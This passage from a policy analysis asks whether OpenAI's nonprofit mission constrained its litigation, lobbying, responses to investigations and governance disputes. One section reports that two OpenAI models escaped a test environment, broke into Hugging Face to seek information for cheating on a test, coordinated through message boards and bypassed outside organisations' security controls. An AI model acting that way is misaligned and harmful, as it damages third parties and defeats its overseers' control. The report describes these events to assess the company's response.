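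Both sides fought hard over evidence in this lawsuit. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records that Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a subpoena in person on a former interim chief executive of OpenAI. It also records that a judge criticised both Musk and OpenAI in July 2025, in what the headline calls an "over-litigated" case. That supports Kwon's claim that subpoenas were routine in this dispute. But the former chief executive had seen the disputed events, while Encode's views on SB 53 had almost nothing to do with them.

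### What the court decided, and what OpenAI did next

OpenAI had some support from the court when it started asking about Musk's allies. OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on 18 June, and on 9 July the court ruled that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant, according to OpenAI's filing, as reported in Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*. A lawyer preparing the subpoenas to Encode a few weeks later could reasonably have thought that questions about the bid were allowed.

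*Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* reports that in August the court changed its position and required OpenAI to wait until the first phase of the trial, on Musk's claims, was over. Musk's lawyers then argued that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" about the bid had no bearing on that phase. On 29 August the magistrate judge, who handled disputes over evidence, temporarily blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's part in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

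The ruling undercut request 9 and weakened the parts of requests 2 and 3 about Meta, but it didn't decide whether OpenAI could question nonprofits. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for how it gathered evidence. *thezvi* treats the criticism as a rebuke for going too far with Encode, which is more than Calvin claimed.

Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had said nothing since. Kwon wrote that the two sides' lawyers had exchanged civil messages. In them, he said, Encode's lawyer denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others. Both accounts could be true if those exchanges came before Encode's formal objection. By October the deadline for gathering evidence had passed, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

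When Meta refused its subpoena, OpenAI conferred with Meta four times and then asked a judge to order Meta to comply. Neither Kwon nor Calvin mentions any such request against Encode. An ordinary legal calculation is enough to explain why OpenAI stopped, since Encode's objection would have been due at about the time of the August ruling, when OpenAI's chances before that judge had just worsened. OpenAI may instead have been showing restraint toward a small nonprofit, or have decided that the documents weren't worth the effort. A harsher explanation is that the subpoena had already served its purpose by using up Encode's time and money.

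### Effects on the recipients

The subpoenas didn't silence the groups that have talked about them. Encode kept campaigning for SB 53, and Calvin waited until the governor had signed it before publishing his account, because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said the demands hadn't worked on him but might have if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated. A group frightened into silence would be unlikely to say so publicly, so the public accounts probably overstate how well critics in general would withstand a subpoena.

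Johnston also says that insurers turned the Midas Project down after the subpoena. Without liability insurance, a watchdog might have to pay for its own defence if a company sued over something it published. Johnston is the only source for the refusals, and some insurers might have avoided a small group that investigates very wealthy companies anyway. Still, a legal demand from one of those companies would probably put an insurer off.

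OpenAI paid a price too. Current and former employees criticised it in public, among them its own head of mission alignment.

### Grants to nonprofits

OpenAI was seeking support from nonprofits at the same time. Johnston noted that it had boasted of "listening sessions" with civil society about the restructuring, but sent the Midas Project legal demands about an open letter it had organised with many of the same organisations.

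The OpenAI Foundation is also becoming one of the largest potential donors to these organisations. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Losing a grant that size would matter to an organisation with a $1 million budget. In March 2026 the Foundation announced a plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year, about 25 times the December total.

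Some nonprofits fear that money on this scale will buy silence. A charity that hopes for a grant next year may decide, without the Foundation asking, not to sign a letter about OpenAI this year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI has said that if the Foundation keeps its stake in the company, its giving can grow with the company's commercial success. If so, grantees have a reason to want OpenAI to do well, and perhaps to stay out of a campaign for a law that would cost it money.

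The first grants may not have had much effect of this kind, because recipients could spend them as they liked and they went mainly to community organisations rather than AI policy groups like Encode. However, community organisations had also joined the petition to Bonta in April 2025, and a future campaign would need them again. Research on corporate giving in other industries gives the worry some support. A useful study of OpenAI would compare what grantees and rejected applicants said about the company before and after the Foundation chose between them.

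Giving money away is a large part of the Foundation's purpose, so it can't avoid the problem by giving nothing. It could let an independent panel choose the recipients, or commit the money for several years so that a grantee could criticise OpenAI without risking the next payment.

### The request to investigate Musk

In April 2026, Kwon asked California and Delaware to investigate Musk. OpenAI's critics had taken a similar step a year earlier, when they petitioned Bonta about the restructuring.

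OpenAI's request to an attorney general about Musk is much weaker evidence of hostility to critics than the subpoenas are. Musk was a competitor who could easily afford lawyers, and an attorney general can ignore a company's request. Encode had to respond to OpenAI's subpoena even though no official had first decided that the questions were reasonable.

### Whether the mission restrained OpenAI

OpenAI served the subpoenas about two months before the recapitalization, when the old agreements that put the mission first in everything were still in force. The charity was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and one of the parties countersuing him. On paper, the mission bound OpenAI more tightly in August 2025 than it does now, yet its lawyers asked a nonprofit with three employees for everything it had on SB 53.

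The mission might still have had some effect, since OpenAI may have considered and rejected harsher steps without outsiders knowing. A company with no mission might have sent the same demands, although Lee's remark suggests that few do. His experience and OpenAI's readiness to suspect its critics of working for rivals both fit the view that a mission makes a company act more harshly. But very few companies have faced a lawsuit from a billionaire competitor over whether they betrayed a charity, so there are few cases to compare with OpenAI's.

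Lee also suggested a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and didn't supervise them closely. Steven Adler, a former employee, thought almost nobody at OpenAI knew this was going on. Kwon mentions OpenAI's counsel and its outside law firm in his posts, but no director or committee. The board may still have reviewed the subpoenas, in which case the directors presumably thought the demands were compatible with the mission. If it didn't, the directors' duty to the mission could not have affected the subpoenas. Minutes or testimony could show whether the board reviewed them.

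Kwon had the full list of requests in front of him when he defended it in October, so poor supervision can't explain his defense. He didn't concede that requests 6 and 7 were too broad, although discovery had closed and OpenAI would have lost no evidence by doing so. The admission might have been embarrassing, and Musk's lawyers might have tried to use it, but it would have been a fairly low-risk way to show that the mission limits how OpenAI treats its critics.

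## OpenAI's lobbying and its dealings with regulators

From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI tried to narrow or stop most of the binding AI safety rules that would have applied to it. In 2026 it began asking for stricter ones. Commercial interest explains the earlier record better than its nonprofit mission does. Either could explain most of what it did in 2026, because by then OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support stricter rules: several states were regulating anyway, its own models had attacked other organisations' systems, and any new rules would bind its competitors too.

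OpenAI's mission doesn't mention regulation, so the best sign of the mission's influence would be the company accepting a useful safety rule that burdened it at least as much as its rivals and didn't help it avoid something worse.

| Date | Measure | What OpenAI wanted | What happened | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU AI Act | No automatic "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | The law gave these models separate, lighter duties | Commercial interest, narrowly |
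| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | No state law; federal rules instead | The governor vetoed it | Commercial interest |
| March 2025 | Federal AI policy | A voluntary federal scheme and relief from state laws | The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws that July | Commercial interest |
| August 2025 | California's SB 53 | Compliance for any developer that had signed certain other commitments | It became law without that exemption | Commercial interest |
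| June 2026 | A federal safety law | Mandatory tests and audits, replacing state safety laws | Congress had not passed one by September | Both predict it |
| August 2026 | Amendments to SB 53 | Monitoring of models during training and testing | OpenAI asked in the last days of the session | Both predict it |
| September 2026 | Four California bills | The governor's signature | They had already passed the legislature | Both predict it |

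### The EU AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. But OpenAI had been asking European officials since 2022 to lighten the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes this lobbying, based on documents TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

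The draft law put its strictest requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In a white paper of September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked the EU to:

- exempt developers of general-purpose systems that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it
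- drop a proposal to label a system high-risk because people might mistake its output for human work, and rely on disclosure rules instead
- let developers make safety updates without a new official assessment
- narrow the high-risk categories in areas such as education and employment

OpenAI was right to object to a draft clause that would have denied the exemption to a developer that had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", because a developer could have kept the exemption by not looking for misuse. Its argument about safety updates was also sensible. The second request had less to do with safety, since it would mainly have kept GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E out of the strictest category.

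OpenAI also presented its structure as a reason to trust the company. The white paper described a nonprofit board "required to put social benefit ahead of all other considerations". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the document as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the proposal about human-looking output and put "foundation models" in a separate category with fewer duties. OpenAI said it had supported that category. The final Act of 2024 kept a separate regime for general-purpose models and required developers of the most powerful ones to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI was not solely responsible for this outcome, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied against putting the heaviest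 duties on companies that build general-purpose systems. No charity controls either company, and this is the main reason to think that commercial interest predicts OpenAI's position slightly better than its nonprofit mission does.

Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's proposed AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning, and OpenAI continued to operate there.

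### SB 1047 and the preference for federal rules

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and test some models before release. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, supported the bill's aim but argued that federal agencies should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons because they have the expertise. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

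Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to enforcement by the state's attorney general and a new state board, but not to anything the bill required of developers. Wiener also called the threat of departures a "tired argument", because the bill would cover any company serving Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune (2024)).

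Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. This was not OpenAI's main reason for opposing the bill, and Newsom disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

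Kwon's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if OpenAI had asked for binding ones. The three bills in Congress that he said OpenAI had endorsed would have supported a testing institute, research and education, but would not have replaced SB 1047's duties. Seven months later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the Trump administration a proposal for working with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Lehane (2025) proposed giving participating companies liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as his example.

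If Congress had agreed, the United States would have had no binding law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Lehane argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would help China catch up. Someone committed to the mission could sincerely believe this. The new administration was also hostile to AI regulation, so a request for mandatory rules would probably have failed. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI also asked for liability protection, which would have benefited any AI company.

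Only Congress can override state laws in this way. It considered a temporary ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to the United States Studies Centre, Republican senators joined Democrats in blocking the ban partly out of concern for states' rights.

### The SB 53 letter

SB 53 was Wiener's second, lighter attempt. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Encode was one of its three sponsors. Anthropic supported it, and several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments. The California State Assembly did not list OpenAI among the opponents in its committee analysis, which supports Kwon's claim that OpenAI never opposed the bill.

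In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) recommended that California consider developers of frontier models compliant with its requirements once they had either signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Code is a voluntary document that helps companies show they meet the AI Act's duties, and CAISI tests models for the US government. OpenAI had already committed to both steps. The letter doesn't name SB 53, but its proposal would have made the bill matter much less.

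The three arrangements ask for quite different things.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement, as the letter describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Send it to EU officials; publish a summary only where necessary | Not mentioned |
| Serious incidents | Report them to California | Report them to EU officials | Not mentioned |
| Government testing | None | EU officials can evaluate models under the AI Act | Tests of capabilities that bear on national security |
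| Enforcement | California's attorney general can seek penalties | EU officials enforce the AI Act | None; the developer takes part voluntarily |

If a developer with a CAISI agreement released a new model without the safety report that SB 53 requires, the attorney general could take it to court. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would have considered that developer compliant, even though its CAISI agreement had nothing to do with publishing reports. The European route was more demanding, but in its letter OpenAI referred to developers that "sign onto" a framework without saying that they must obey it, so a developer that signed the code and then broke it could still have counted as compliant in California.

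This is why Encode's Nathan Calvin argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from SB 53's central requirements. He seems to be right, because the bill applied mainly to the largest developers, which could easily have obtained one of the two commitments.

OpenAI called its proposal harmonisation and said it wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. Lehane wrote that federal testers had access to sensitive information and national security expertise that a state could not match. In a public post the next day, OpenAI made the same recommendation and urged California to keep supporting smaller developers. Duplicate reporting is a real problem, because a company that must describe one accident in different formats to several governments spends money without making anyone safer. But regulators who accept each other's work usually check that their requirements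 are roughly equivalent, and those of a CAISI agreement were not.

The enacted California law can reduce duplication without a general exemption. It lets state officials designate a federal standard for incident reporting if that standard is at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaks California law if it fails to do so. OpenAI could have proposed this kind of arrangement, which requires developers to meet a standard rather than just sign an agreement.

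Lehane also used the mission as an argument in the letter. He wrote that OpenAI "is a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", and that AI anchored in democratic values was foundational to that mission. But a for-profit subsidiary ran the business, and Lehane had changed the mission from ensuring that AGI goes well to building AI. That wording helps the case against regulation, because a company whose purpose is to build AI has more reason to resist rules that slow it down.

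Commercial interest predicts the letter better than the mission does, though little money was at stake in California alone. SB 53 mostly required OpenAI to write and publish documents, some of which it already published. OpenAI probably cared more about influencing other states, since Lehane told Newsom that California was most effective "when it sets the path for other states". The hardening view, that OpenAI fights rules even when they cost little to follow, could also explain the letter. But the letter is courteous and offers an alternative, so it is weak evidence for that view. OpenAI's demand for Encode's communications about the same bill, served the same month, fits that view better.

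Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Lehane then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Calvin told Goldman that this was deeply at odds with his experience. Both descriptions may be sincere. OpenAI took no formal position against SB 53, but it asked for a change that would have removed most of the bill's effect on the company.

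That December OpenAI opposed another disclosure rule, which would have required developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a model's training data. A company lawyer urged California legislators not to adopt it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). OpenAI was fighting copyright lawsuits, and such disclosures could have helped the people suing it. Its mission doesn't clearly imply a position on copyright, so commercial interest is again the better predictor.

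### Political money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying has been modest for a company of its size. It reported about $1.8 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025, excluding state lobbying. In February 2026, it told staff that it would not itself give to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, personally gave $50 million to two political committees in 2025, about 17 times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying that year. Half went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes what its backers consider excessive AI regulation, and half to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

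OpenAI itself did not make these gifts, and it has at times taken a different side from Leading the Future. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that OpenAI now says it has supported. But the two aren't fully separate, because Lehane reportedly helped set up the committee, and a legislator who hears from OpenAI's lobbyists may well remember how much its president can spend.

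Brockman told Wired that his political giving served the mission of making AI benefit humanity. He may believe that, but he also owns part of OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz funded the same committee without any such mission, so commercial interest is enough to predict such a gift. OpenAI's governing documents don't restrict these gifts. Brockman isn't a director, and the California agreement sets no conditions on what executives do with their own money.

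### The alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it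 violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Calvin, by then also a vice president at Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. OpenAI had subpoenaed both him and the Midas Project the year before, so neither was a neutral judge. Their complaint still has some force, because OpenAI wrote the framework, was responsible for any ambiguity in it, and could have amended it before the release. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Both the rule's meaning and the model's abilities were therefore uncertain, and OpenAI resolved each question in the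 way that allowed the release.

Commercial interest predicts that choice somewhat better than the mission does, because OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. The choice is still compatible with the mission, since the extra safeguards might have added little if the staff who reviewed the model honestly concluded that it lacked autonomy.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Penalties could have run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Developers can write their own safety plans and change them, but they must be honest about whether they follow them. If California had adopted the proposal in Lehane's letter, OpenAI might not have had even that duty, and Johnston might have had no law to cite.

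### The 2026 plan for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a binding federal law that would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for an independent audit every year. CAISI would test the most capable models before release. The plan also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, a clear change from the protections Lehane had requested 15 months earlier.

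Two parts of the plan would protect OpenAI's business. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism," in which states develop similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a single national law.

The plan came a day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also just released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi (2026) observed that the draft ran to 269 pages and that people were already arguing about how far it would override state laws.

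OpenAI says it changed its position because the technology had changed, citing AI's growing role in AI research and the risks of cyberattack and loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the new position, because it happened a month later. Commercial interest explains it as well as OpenAI's account does. California and New York had passed safety laws and Illinois was following, so OpenAI faced binding rules in any case, and one national law would be cheaper to follow than several state ones.

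OpenAI cites its mission in the plan too, writing that if AGI is to benefit all of humanity, "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". In August 2025 it had invoked the same mission while asking California to accept voluntary commitments in place of legal duties. Knowing the mission alone would not have been enough to predict which of these positions OpenAI would take.

In July, Lehane (2026) continued the argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presenting the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a move toward a common baseline.

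### The attack on Hugging Face and the call for stricter rules

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

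This counts in OpenAI's favour, though perhaps not by much. Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the response and published its own technical account, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. Its later disclosures are better evidence of openness. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff revealed that the models had coordinated with one another through message boards. By 30 September, the company had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had got past their security controls or otherwise harmed their websites or services, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some of them might never have found out otherwise. But investigators were already asking about other incidents by then. A company that expects investigators to find something is usually better off disclosing it first, so either the mission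 or commercial interest could explain the notices.

OpenAI also paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. It said the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was a real sacrifice, although another attack could have cost OpenAI far more in lawsuits and lost customers.

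On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. No other major developer had asked for changes to the law.

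Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller competitors, but that they might also be necessary. The moat argument is weakened by the fact that SB 53's framework requirement applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups would bear the new costs only if California later extended the rules to them.

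A law would have helped OpenAI more against rivals of its own size. OpenAI was already paying for monitoring, so the law would mainly have made those rivals pay for it too. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that Elon Musk's xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. If so, a binding rule would improve both safety and OpenAI's competitive position, and OpenAI's support for one doesn't show which of the two motivated it.

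Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. He found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". The request came very late, shortly before the legislature finished for the year.

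### The four California bills

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane (2026) acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks | The assessors, and developers that hire them |
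| AB 1405 | Set standards for AI auditors | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits, parental controls and other protections for children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic genes, or equipment for making them, to follow screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies |

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to win legislators' votes, though it could still have influenced Newsom. OpenAI (2026) had supported SB 1119 slightly earlier, in a letter of 28 August praising the bill's "thoughtful, meaningful safeguards". SB 1119 would probably cost OpenAI the most of the four, so it is the best candidate for a case where the mission mattered.

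Before it backed SB 1119, OpenAI had proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and children. Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote SB 1119, said the initiative would have locked existing protections into the state constitution and made them very hard to strengthen. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, published by his office, he accused the company of trying to "hijack" his previous law. By the time OpenAI backed SB 1119, it already offered parental controls and faced a multistate investigation that covered its treatment of minors. Supporting the bill fit the company's mission and also made sense given its legal position.

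Lehane's post went further than the bills, promising that OpenAI would support international agreement on when to slow or halt AI development and accepting that this could hold back progress in model capabilities. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws had made a similar demand after the Hugging Face reports. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, asks leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. OpenAI has so far made only general promises. If it accepted a binding limit of this kind, it would give up something very valuable, and its mission would explain that decision much better than profit would.

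The next agreement OpenAI joined was a nonbinding White House framework, which it and other developers accepted around the end of September. The framework included promises of more internal oversight and independent audits. Lehane said that it was "also in our self-interest" for people to feel that OpenAI was building AI safely. He was probably right, and his remark shows that OpenAI doesn't claim to act from the mission alone.

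### Responses to investigations

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI that is mostly about consumers. New York's attorney general subpoenaed documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and methods of keeping users engaged. OpenAI said that it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Almost any company preparing to go public would say the same, so the statement is weak evidence of either motive.

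Alabama followed in August with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Robertson, 2026) makes 16 requests on behalf of the state's attorney general. They cover the test that led to the attack, any similar incidents, and the names of employees who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. The subpoena names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company.

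Alabama also instructs OpenAI to read the requests "as broad as possible". This somewhat supports Kwon's claim, in defence of OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, that lawyers routinely begin with sweeping demands. But Alabama was investigating an attack by OpenAI's own models, while Encode, one of the nonprofits, had not attacked anyone. OpenAI also had the lawyers and money to respond, whereas Encode had three employees.

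California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the attack in September and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also looking into OpenAI and other developers. When Bonta sued in November, he accused OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. No court has yet ruled on that accusation.

OpenAI had treated Bonta very differently in May 2025, when it chose not to press its arguments about the limits of his authority. It needed his consent to restructure then, whereas in 2026 he could use its documents to seek penalties. If the stonewalling charge is true, the change is what we would expect if OpenAI were following its commercial interest rather than its mission, since the public needed its candour at least as much after the attack as before the restructuring.

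## What happened when directors and employees objected

OpenAI's mission could also restrain the company if directors and employees hold management to it. Four disputes of this kind became public between 2023 and 2026. Only the one over exit agreements clearly changed the company's conduct, and that change came after journalists exposed the terms.

| Date | Who objected | Their power | Their objection | Outcome |
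|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Four of the nonprofit's six directors | Full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive | Sam Altman had not been candid with them | Altman returned within days, and three of the four left the board |
| May 2024 | Departing employees | They could refuse to sign and talk to journalists | Exit terms put their equity at risk if they criticised OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
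| October 2025 | Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment | No known authority over lawsuits | OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit critics | OpenAI defended the subpoenas; Achiam stayed until July 2026 |
| October 2026 | Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed | They could appeal to OpenAI's oversight bodies | The dismissals would discourage work with outside evaluators | OpenAI stood by the dismissals |

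### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its work. The board gave the public no examples. The four directors behind the decision were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the other three left.

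The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also faulted the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or warning to important stakeholders.

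On that account, the dismissal was not about safety, but it may still have been about the mission, because a board can apply the mission only to decisions it knows about. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, he had weakened the board's oversight of safety, whether or not any particular product alarmed it. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't see how the firm weighed claims like hers.

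Former directors again criticised Altman's honesty at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026). Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe.

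Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in the same lawsuit is more useful for understanding why the board lost. He said he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either. He also described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By his account, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

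Toner's position makes some sense, because OpenAI's survival is only a means to its mission. If a company has become dangerous and nobody can oversee it, closing it might be the right decision. But the board could not stop the work itself, because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was offering jobs to the people who built it. If the directors had held out, much the same team would probably have continued at Microsoft, which no charity controls. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred Altman running OpenAI under a weakened charity to Altman working at Microsoft.

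### Why legal control was not enough

The board had the right to choose who ran OpenAI, but it could not make employees stay or investors provide more money. OpenAI's value depended on both, so the people the board was supposed to govern could take away most of what it controlled.

The employees' shares made their threat more credible. An engineer with $1 million in OpenAI shares, for example, would have had good reason to stay if nearly everyone else did, because the shares would keep their value. But if nearly everyone left, the shares might become almost worthless, and Microsoft was offering a job. The best choice therefore depended on what colleagues would do, which a letter with 700 signatures made clear. Even an engineer who privately agreed with the board would have had reason to sign.

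Investors had similar leverage, because the planned sale of employees' shares needed buyers and OpenAI needed far more computing power. After Altman returned, Microsoft, the largest investor, received a non-voting observer seat on the board, Silicon UK reports. The charity still kept all its legal powers.

The directors also made the threat easier to carry out by refusing to explain themselves, which left employees to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. Both sides appealed to the mission, and the employees' letter accused the directors of not caring about it. The board might have won if it had documented its case, found a successor whom staff accepted and reached an agreement with Microsoft, but it would still have needed the consent of people who had no legal say.

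The board's defeat complicates the view that a nonprofit mission constrains a developer when independent people hold enforceable powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring in 2025, had an advantage the board lacked. Even if employees had left for Microsoft, the charity's assets would have remained under the two states' supervision.

### The exit agreements

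In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web. Many other former employees said nothing, and the journalist Kelsey Piper explained one reason in Vox that month.

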